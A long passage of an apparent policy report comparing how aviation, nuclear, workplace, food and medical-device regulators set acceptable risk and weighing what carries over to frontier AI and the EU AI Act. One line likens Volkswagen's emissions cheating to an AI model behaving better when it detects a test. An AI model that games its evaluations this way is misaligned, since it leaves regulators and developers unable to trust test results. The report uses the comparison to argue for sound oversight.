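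Butler and Finelli also looked for ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause them. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the falling failure rates of six programs from an earlier experiment and estimated that the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

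Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together only once in a million runs. But in a well-known 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of the same data, which Daniels and Tudor cite, put the gain from voting among three versions at a factor of five to nine, which is useful but far too small to close the gap.

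Faster computers help more. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation than in the early 1990s. But the main doubts are then whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the engineers can trust the program that checks the answers.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail the next day. Any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless the engineers can justify keeping the earlier ones. A developer that updates its AI model every few months would keep restarting the count.

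The same bound applies to the two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch. Alder would accept a 1 in 100 chance of a severe incident per year, so it would need 300 years without one to support its claim from experience alone. Birch's limit is 1 in 10,000, so it would need 30,000 years. If twenty developers had identical models that never changed, they could pool 300 years of experience in 15 years.

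Counting failures works well for modest targets. If a model gives no harmful answers of a certain kind in 30,000 conversations that resemble real use, its developer can show that it gives such answers in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Counting failures isn't feasible for severe incidents that might happen once in centuries.

### Whether good practice is evidence of safety

Aviation authorities could not test software for 340,000 years, so they had to approve it on other grounds. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at the British Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software. It had certified the aircraft anyway. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the position behind DO-178B as requiring a very low probability of failure, then adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification"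 because nobody could prove that the software met the requirement. They concede that some people called this a caricature.

There is a sensible argument for relying on process here. If a method of writing software has produced safe programs before, the next program from the same method will probably be safe too. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how strong that inference is. Suppose a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, each project is an independent trial, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method. The probability that the next project will succeed is then

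(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next program will fall short. To get that chance down to 1 in 1,000, the method would need 998 successes in a row. A "success" here means that a program achieved its very low failure rate, which nobody can confirm until it has been in use for a very long time. The projects must also be similar, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good measure of similarity between programs. They ask whether building software to land an aircraft is like building software to fly it.

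Standards prescribe more rigorous techniques where the consequences of failure are worse, so software built to a higher level should be less likely to fail. In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asked how much evidence there was that it is, and questioned the assumptions behind the standards. If the evidence is missing, a manufacturer may pay heavily to meet the top level without anyone knowing how much safer the software is as a result.

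Ten years later, Littlewood and Strigini found that people who relied on IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the recommended practices for a system's SIL allowed them to claim about the system. They called this "astonishing". Nobody was collecting even simple evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program turned out to be false.

Daniels and Tudor cite aviation's safety record to defend the process. When they wrote, 27,012 commercial jets were in service, and airlines had nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. In that time, investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software that met the standard but failed to implement its requirements correctly.

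A fleet of about 27,000 jets, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs 3 billion hours in about 37 years, so the industry is approaching an amount of experience that no single program could gather in testing. But these hours are spread across many programs, which ran on aircraft with trained pilots and backup systems, and investigators studied every serious accident. There is no comparable fleet whose developers ignored the standard, so it is hard to say how much credit the standard deserves for the safety of these aircraft.

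The record also depends on the words "implement its requirements correctly". Daniels and Tudor describe accidents in which the software did exactly what its specification called for. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because its software delayed the thrust reversers and spoilers, which help slow the aircraft. The requirements allowed these only when both main wheels carried weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements and pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the weakness lies in the requirements, and want engineers to put more effort into them.

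A frontier AI developer can make little use of this defence. Aviation engineers write down what the software should do and trace each piece of code to a requirement. An AI developer trains a model on data and then tests how it behaves, without a full specification to check it against. AI development therefore has no close equivalent to the part of the job that the aviation process seems to do well.

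A 2018 trial at the University of Warwick provides some direct evidence about individual techniques. Daniels and Tudor report that three people used different methods to look for 48 errors planted in car software, and all three methods found all 48. A mathematical tool called Modelworks found one more that nobody had planted, and worked 60 to 80 per cent faster. Tudor's company makes the tool, and the trial was small. The trial also measured the errors people found, not how often the finished software would fail, so even a larger trial of this kind would not connect the techniques to a SIL.

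Littlewood and Strigini suggest that process evidence is better used to judge the chance that a program has no faults at all. Good practice aims to remove every fault, so it bears mainly on that chance. A careful team might give an assessor reason to be 99 per cent sure that a small program is perfect. That claim is meaningful, but it doesn't show how often the program will fail if the assessor is wrong. Matching practices to a failure rate, as IEC 61508 does, confuses the chance that a program is perfect with how often it will fail if it isn't.

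McDermid and others prefer evidence about the product itself, which is the idea behind the safety case. *Software Safety Arguments* proposes a framework for this, because it is often impossible to tell, before or during operation, whether software from a prescribed process is safe enough. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) adds that engineers can sometimes measure reliability, and that those who merely follow a standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk. However, McDermid concluded that neither following a process nor gathering product evidence readily shows that developers have reduced software risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

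Ladkin (2005) thought people should give up claims of very low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. An authority could then refuse to allow the system, allow it with limited confidence, or relax the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini say that relaxing the requirement would rightly turn the decision into a social and political one about acceptable risk, which they prefer to claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

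### Requiring firms to plan

Some governments have built systems of regulation around process. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule limits a result, such as the amount of pollution leaving the chimney. A management-based rule requires a firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, and usually to carry out that plan.

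Coglianese and Lazer's main example is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food safety system. A meat processor following it maps each stage of production and looks for points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, such as the cooking step that kills bacteria. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature, decides how to monitor the limit and what to do when something goes wrong, and keeps records for inspectors. Under the general American rules they describe, firms choose these limits themselves. HACCP therefore has the same specification gap as ISO 31000, one step further down.

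Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work best where regulators find it hard to measure results and where firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technical solution to suit them all. Firms must also know more than the government about their own risks. Even then, the regulator must be able to check the plans and penalise firms that write bad ones or don't follow them.

How much checking is necessary depends on the firm's incentives. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a danger that the regulator would force the firm to fix for $1 million. The expected gain falls to zero, so the firm would rather not plan. An AI developer has the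 same reason to avoid testing for a dangerous ability if finding it would delay a profitable release.

Where planning costs money and most of the benefit goes to other people, firms have too little reason either to plan or to act on their plans. Coglianese and Lazer think this is the most common situation, and the most demanding for regulators, who must enforce both the planning and its implementation. If regulators check only the planning, firms may not put in place the costly safeguards they planned. If regulators cannot judge the planning, firms will write plans that are cheap to carry out.

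### What happened when governments tried it

The best-known test concerns toxic chemicals. Fourteen American states had adopted laws requiring factories to plan how they would control these chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes at roughly 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than plants elsewhere, and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

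Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law, reported that toxic emissions fell by 87 per cent between 1990 and 1999 and partly credited the law. But Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law. Bennear's design separates the effect of the laws from the national trend, although states that chose to pass them may have differed in other ways.

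Her result is encouraging because some of these laws were weak. In Massachusetts, a firm had to write a plan but did not have to follow it, and the public could not read it. Yet about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Using fewer chemicals often saves money, so firms that had to look for savings had a financial reason to act on what they found. An AI developer has no such reason to adopt a safeguard that drives customers away.

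The data come from factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of state programmes and the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, finds strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution. It also warns that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. If a planning law leads a factory to measure its emissions properly for the first time, it might report higher releases even though its conduct is improving.

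*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) examined the US requirement that juice producers adopt HACCP plans. The study used national data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group. It estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year.

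That estimate is based on actual illnesses, which makes it more persuasive than a count of completed plans. However, outbreak data miss many cases because most people with food poisoning never become part of an official investigation. The juice rule also set a numerical standard alongside the process. According to Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*, the government's scientific advisers had recommended HACCP together with a "5-log" standard, and the final rule included one, which requires producers to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe in their juice by a factor of 100,000. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the process and the standard.

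For meat, too, the effect of HACCP is hard to separate from the effect of testing the product. The US Department of Agriculture found 10 to 60 per cent less *Salmonella*, depending on the product, after it introduced HACCP in the late 1990s, but it had also set performance standards for *Salmonella* and tested samples against them. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) argues that the Supreme Beef court case later weakened the department's power to enforce its rules.

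Coglianese and Lazer report that the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the meat rule in 44 of them. In 42 cases, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The plants examined were fewer than 1 per cent of the total, so the share across the industry may have been different. Still, *Salmonella* fell during years when many plants seem to have done the hazard analysis, the central part of the process, badly. Perhaps even a poor plan helps, or perhaps the sampling caused most of the decline. Either way, an inspector could not have judged how safe the meat was from the paperwork.

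The department had inspectors in every plant, but most had learned to inspect carcasses by sight and smell and could not judge whether a hazard analysis was sound. Two of its largest offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors about once a year. In about half of these visits, the product line under inspection was not running, so the inspector could only read the records. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply.

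Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted in *Management-Based Strategies* that there were few empirical studies. The better studies since then suggest that planning requirements can reduce harm that happens often enough to measure, but they provide much less evidence about rare disasters. In the American chemical industry, damage claims fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but the main federal rule on planning for accidents dates from 1992, so it cannot have caused all of the decline.

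### How limits on results can fail

Fixed limits do not always work, which weakens the argument for adopting them when process rules produce poor results. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a performance-based rule depends on the government's ability to measure the result. In a meat plant, inspectors can test only a few samples, and the company sometimes has to ship the meat before the laboratory results arrive. For chemical explosions, the only useful measure of performance may be whether an explosion occurs.

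A uniform limit can also demand too much of some firms and too little of others, because their costs and circumstances differ. Firms may learn to satisfy the measurement instead of reducing the harm. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The limit was precise and the cars passed, but they polluted far more on the road. An AI model that behaves better when it detects a test would make a limit on its test results unreliable in the same way.

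Regulators can require both a plan and a fixed result, as they did for juice. The firm's plan must achieve a set reduction in microbes, and the plan lets inspectors check more than a handful of samples. This is only possible because scientists know how to measure the reduction.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Several of the conditions that favour management-based regulation hold for frontier AI. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly. Models and safeguards change quickly, so a rule prescribing particular techniques would soon be outdated. Developers also know far more than governments about how they trained their models and what their tests found.

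Frontier AI is also easier to oversee because only a few companies build the most capable models. A government could read each company's plan closely and even keep inspectors on site. The American rule on chemical safety covers more than 25,000 sites, too many for officials to approve every plan beforehand. Coglianese and Lazer recommend early government involvement where the criteria for a good plan are unclear or firms have reasons to hide what they learn, and both are true of frontier AI.

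The incentives are less favourable for AI. Developers want to avoid a scandal, as food companies do, and their customers value reliable products, but most of the harm from a severe attack would fall on people who are neither. Coglianese and Lazer observe that food companies underinvest in safety partly because investigators struggle to trace contamination to a particular plant, and attacks may be just as hard to trace to a particular model. Regulators therefore probably have to enforce both planning and implementation for frontier AI.

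An official can check that a developer ran the tests in its plan, but probably cannot yet judge whether passing them is enough. A trained food inspector can compare a pasteuriser's temperature with well-established figures for killing bacteria, but there are no comparable figures for how much a given safeguard reduces the risk that someone will use a model to make a weapon.

Regulators would also find it hard to learn from experience. *Salmonella* regularly turns up in samples, so the Department of Agriculture could see whether contamination was falling. A regulator of frontier AI could count near misses, such as attacks that a developer detected and blocked. It would have to assume that fewer near misses mean a lower risk of catastrophe, but a developer that stopped looking for them would also report fewer.

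## How other industries decide how much risk is acceptable

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and factories have settled on figures for acceptable risk, mostly by deciding how a new danger should compare with the risks people already lived with. Medical device makers set their own criteria, and an outside reviewer decides whether they may sell the device.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

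British regulators derived aviation's best-known risk figure in the 1960s while setting standards for the supersonic airliner Concorde. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses the figure, and an appendix to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the reasoning behind it.

The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10 per cent of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electrical supply. The systems of a new aircraft, they reasoned, should together cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours:

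10<sup>-6</sup> × 0.1 = 10<sup>-7</sup> per flight hour

To check a design against that total, a manufacturer would have to analyse every system and add up the results, which the regulators found somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, or ways in which its systems could fail and bring it down. They gave each an equal share of the total:

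10<sup>-7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. *AMJ 25.1309*, the European version of the guidance, calls the figure of 100 failure conditions an arbitrary assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk.

The only judgement about acceptable risk in the derivation is that the systems in new aircraft should be no more dangerous than those in aircraft already flying. That is easy to accept when people already fly in large numbers and know roughly how often aircraft crash. The same judgement can't be made for a technology without a predecessor, because there is no existing level of risk to compare it with.

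The FAA's regulation requires only that catastrophic failure conditions be "extremely improbable". Its non-binding guidance gives the numerical limits, which become stricter as the consequences get worse.

| Severity | Effect of the failure condition | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | about 10<sup>-3</sup> |
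| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | about 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10<sup>-9</sup> |

Besides meeting the numerical threshold, a manufacturer must show the FAA that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has left them unchanged since the 1970s because aircraft designed under the whole body of guidance have been acceptably safe in service. The original estimate could be rough because accident records from later flights could be used to check it.

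### Nuclear power and the risks of everyday life

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then worked on a general statement of how safe nuclear plants should be. It published a version in 1983, evaluated it for two years and adopted the final goals in 1986.

The NRC set the acceptable risk from a reactor as a fraction of other risks faced by people living nearby. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of that from all other accidents. For the population of the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of that from all other causes. Many commenters from industry thought 0.1 per cent would be hard to achieve and 1 per cent would be more appropriate.

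NRC analysts commonly take the risk of accidental death in the United States as about 5 in 10,000 a year. The first goal then works out as

5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> × 0.001 = 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per year

or one in 2 million. To estimate whether a plant meets this, engineers have to model the weather, the evacuation and the dose each person receives. They can more easily estimate how often the reactor's core would be damaged, so the NRC also uses a subsidiary figure of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A reactor at that figure meets the first goal as long as core damage has less than a 1 in 200 chance of promptly killing a given neighbour.

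The subsidiary figure is not very strict for a whole country, since a hundred reactors exactly at the limit would have a core-damage accident about once a century. The goals also cover only deaths. At Fukushima in 2011, radiation killed nobody promptly, but the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people, a harm that a limit on prompt deaths would not include.

The 1986 policy was not a regulation, so a plant could not break the law merely by missing a goal. The NRC mainly used the policy when deciding whether to make existing plants install new safety features. The NRC staff's *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1998) recommended changes, partly to bring the statement into line with NRC practice at the time.

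### British limits and the duty between them

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, uses an upper and a lower limit to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the upper limit on the risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of society. HSE treats risks above these levels as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. It calls risks below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" and would not usually ask for them to be reduced further. Between the upper and lower limits, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of the benefits, but whoever creates it must keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

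HSE justifies the lower limit by comparing it with everyday risks. A person's risk of death from all causes is about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and using electricity carries a risk of roughly 1 in a million. The upper limits come from HSE's earlier work on nuclear power stations. They reflect international agreements and were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, so, as HSE admits, they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the death rate in agriculture, forestry and related work was about 1 in 13,000, well below the limit for workers.

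HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this general limit on a decision by ministers about a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After Parliament discussed reports on the danger the installations posed, ministers decided that, with improvements, the risk was just tolerable.

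By that criterion, the hypothetical developer Alder should not have released its model, because its 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a severe incident is five times too high. Birch's limit of 1 in 10,000 is strict enough. The comparison is rough, because HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and Alder's definition of a severe incident includes injuries and financial loss.

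The limits on individual risk would lead to the opposite conclusion. If Alder's incident killed 50 random people in a country of 67 million, it would add less than one in a billion to each person's yearly risk of death, far below the broadly acceptable level. A product could kill an average of 67 people a year in that country without raising anyone's yearly risk by more than 1 in a million. A limit for frontier AI would therefore have to cover the total harm as well as the risk to each person.

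### Gross disproportion

ALARP governs most risks in the British system because most fall between the limits. The courts settled its meaning in 1949 in a case about a coal mine, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

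HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year and will run for 25 years. To value removing that risk, the company multiplies the number of casualties by the value of preventing each one, the yearly chance of an explosion and the number of years. HSE's values for preventing casualties date from 2003.

| Casualties | Number | Value of preventing each | Expected benefit over 25 years |
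|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend no more than the expected benefit of £9,283. Under ALARP, it has to multiply that benefit by a disproportion factor. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely in this case, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. It would probably have to pay for a £60,000 safety system, even though that is more than six times the expected benefit, but it could decline one that cost £200,000.

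The answer depends heavily on the estimated explosion rate. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If explosions were three times as likely, the ceiling would rise to about £280,000, and the company could no longer easily refuse the £200,000 system.

There is also no formula for the factor. HSE inspectors use rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They set the factor at up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE makes the final judgement case by case, so applying ALARP still requires a decision about how much protection people deserve.

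Under Boehm's stopping rule, the firm in the earlier testing example stopped after three weeks, or after five if it counted everyone's losses equally. The duty, with a factor of 10, would require it to test for eight. After subtracting the firm's own savings, the eighth week costs it about eight times as much as third parties save, and the ninth about 17 times as much. But if a competitor's launch raised the cost of delay to $3 million a week, the firm could stop after six weeks. Competition can therefore increase the risk to outsiders under ALARP, though never beyond the upper limit.

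Most employers never do this calculation. HSE usually asks whether they follow good practice, which it works out with employers, trade unions and professional bodies. It does not treat a stricter standard as good practice just because a few firms have adopted it. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice, the employer has to compare the risk with the cost from first principles. A frontier AI developer would often be in that position, and if it adopted stronger safeguards, its rivals would not have to copy them until a regulator had endorsed them.

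The British government is now changing parts of this system. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* criticised an overly conservative culture and said that the government, not individual regulators, must set the national standard for tolerable risk. It also proposed replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that a court had already called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. If "proportionate" came to mean a factor of 1, the chemical company's ceiling would fall from £93,000 to about £9,300, even though the danger would be the same.

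According to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*, the prime minister accepted all the recommendations in principle. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the Treasury expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. The people who bear the risk may object to the new balance, but they will know which government chose it.

### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers are in the position closest to that of an AI developer. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level. A manufacturer's top management must write a policy for choosing the criteria that takes account of regulations, the current state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns. The manufacturer puts the criteria for a particular device in its risk management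 plan, assesses each risk against them, and then judges whether the overall residual risk is acceptable given the device's medical benefits.

Suppose a company makes a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein, and decides to accept one serious overdose per million uses. A reviewer can check that the company chose this figure under its policy before it saw the results, and that its tests support the estimate. The reviewer can also compare the figure with the record of other pumps. If they cause one serious overdose per 10 million uses, the company will have trouble explaining why its patients should accept ten times the risk.

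The reviewer does not have to treat the company's criteria as final. In the European Union, manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so a pump that meets the company's own limit may still need a better alarm. For most devices that pose more than a low risk, the reviewer is a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration weighs the probable benefits of a new high-risk device against its probable risks, and must approve the device before the company can sell it.

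This makes self-chosen criteria much safer than they would be alone. Reviewers of medical devices can also weigh risk and benefit for the same people, because the patient who might suffer an overdose is the person who needs the drug. Most of the severe risks of frontier AI lack this advantage.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a manufacturer's judgement can also undermine a regulator's limit. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

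Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure, which would also have set off several other warnings. During development, Boeing had also changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far as in the original design.

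The classification determined which limit applied. The limit for a major failure condition is about 10<sup>-5</sup> per flight hour, 10,000 times less strict than the limit for a catastrophic one. The rule against single failures also does not apply to major conditions, so Boeing could let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it would have had to change the design no matter how reliable the sensor was.

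In October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots were dealing with conflicting warnings. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA could have challenged the classification, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification. The FAA followed the law's instructions in the 2024 guidance, which puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots will respond. A manufacturer may count on pilots to correct a failure only if this does not require exceptional skill or strength, and only if the assumption is consistent with service experience and acceptable studies of pilot behavior. The limit of one in a billion did not change, because the weakness was in the assumptions that determined when it applied. An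 AI developer that tests its own model and decides which danger level it has reached has the same opportunity to avoid the strictest requirements.

### What made the numbers possible

Accident and death records helped regulators choose limits, which is a separate task from showing that a product meets them. The records gave the Concorde regulators a starting figure and let the NRC and HSE compare industrial risks with everyday ones. Frontier AI has no long record of catastrophes, but a government could borrow a limit from elsewhere. For example, it could limit all frontier models together to a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of killing 50 or more people in one event. If it divided this equally among twenty developers, much as the Concorde regulators divided their total among 100 failure conditions, each developer's limit would be 1 in 100,000 a year.

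To show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that it met this threshold, each developer would need about 300,000 years without such an event. Nuclear engineers cannot wait that long either, so they estimate the risk for a whole plant by combining the failure rates of its pumps, valves and generators, which they know from long use. This method requires a reasonably complete list of what can go wrong, which is easier to compile for a reactor because it stays in one place with a known amount of fuel. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses, and users can connect it to new tools after its release. Attackers also look for the safeguard most likely to fail, so a measured failure rate may no longer hold once they find a new method.

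Aircraft and medical device regulators can also refuse approval, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to produce evidence and lets reviewers reject weak assumptions. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to obtain a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. Legislators could introduce that requirement fairly quickly, but the regulator would still have to decide what evidence to accept, and it would lack the accident records and bounded hazards that regulators in other industries rely on.

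## The EU AI Act: acceptable risk without a stated level

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some companies to reduce the risks of their AI to an acceptable level. It defines risk much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does, so harm to outsiders counts in full. But the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk and no method for working one out.

The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes almost no duties on most others. "High-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place on a course, fall in between. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and the strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk". Frontier developers are mostly subject to the rules for models, but the Act's main provision on acceptable risk, Article 9, covers high-risk systems.

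### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

Article 9 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. Under paragraph 1 of the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must set up, document and maintain a risk management system.

Paragraph 2 lists steps, much like those of ISO 31000, that the company must repeat throughout the software's life. The company identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the software as intended. For example, the software might mark down women who have taken career breaks. The company also evaluates the risks of foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. After release,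 it looks for further risks in data from actual use. It must then adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks it has identified.

Paragraph 3 limits these requirements to risks that the company can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or by giving its customers adequate technical information. This spares companies from answering for things they cannot influence. But read literally, it also excludes any serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce, even though such a risk may be the best reason not to sell the product. A court might avoid that result by relying on paragraph 5, which covers the system's overall residual risk.

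Under paragraph 4, the company must consider how its measures interact with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023), which analyses the Commission's draft, describes Article 9 as a backup for those requirements. A company could meet all of them and still have a dangerous product, so Article 9 makes it look for the remaining risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. If the company sets that level too high, the other requirements may not make up for it.

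Paragraph 5, where the acceptance criterion should be, requires measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges. The provider has to judge first because it runs the process, and most providers of systems such as hiring software also certify their own compliance. A national authority or a court may review the judgement later, but the paragraph sets no level of acceptable risk for the provider or the reviewer to apply.

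Paragraph 5 ranks the measures but doesn't limit how much risk may remain after the company applies them. The company should first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, it then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate. It also gives its customers information and, if necessary, training, and it must consider how much they are likely to know.

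Paragraphs 6 to 8 deal with testing, and paragraph 8 comes closest to requiring a number. Before release, the company must test the software against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The company might require 95 per cent confidence that the software shortlists equally qualified men and women at rates no more than 2 percentage points apart. A competitor could choose 10 points, because the Act does not set a maximum. Both must choose before testing, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, so neither should relax its threshold after seeing a bad result.

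Paragraph 9 requires providers to consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 lets companies that already manage risk under other EU laws combine the two processes.

### The dispute over "as far as possible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal seemed stricter. It also required residual risk to be acceptable, but providers had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable because a provider can always take one more measure and needs to know when it may stop.

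Their evidence came from medical device regulation. The Commission had taken the phrase from EU rules on those devices but left out the exception for measures that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. It had also interpreted the phrase narrowly before, objecting in 2010 that ISO 14971 let manufacturers consider cost, much as the British ALARP duty does. ISO then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce risks without regard to economic considerations.

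The organisations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep any cost analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers were presumably still weighing costs, but reviewers could not see how from the official file, so a rule meant to be strict had made this key decision harder to check.

In practice, reviewers came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that the term meant something close to current good practice in the industry. They expected AI companies to look to the largest technology firms for examples of good practice, and noted that Google had announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. If good practice in the industry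 defines acceptable risk, competition can raise the accepted level of risk across the industry, much as a competitor's launch shortened testing under Boehm's stopping rule.

The European Parliament proposed that residual risk should be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred this proposal and drew on the law of negligence to explain it. A reasonable provider considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much less useful it would make the product. For instance, very low speed limits would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless.

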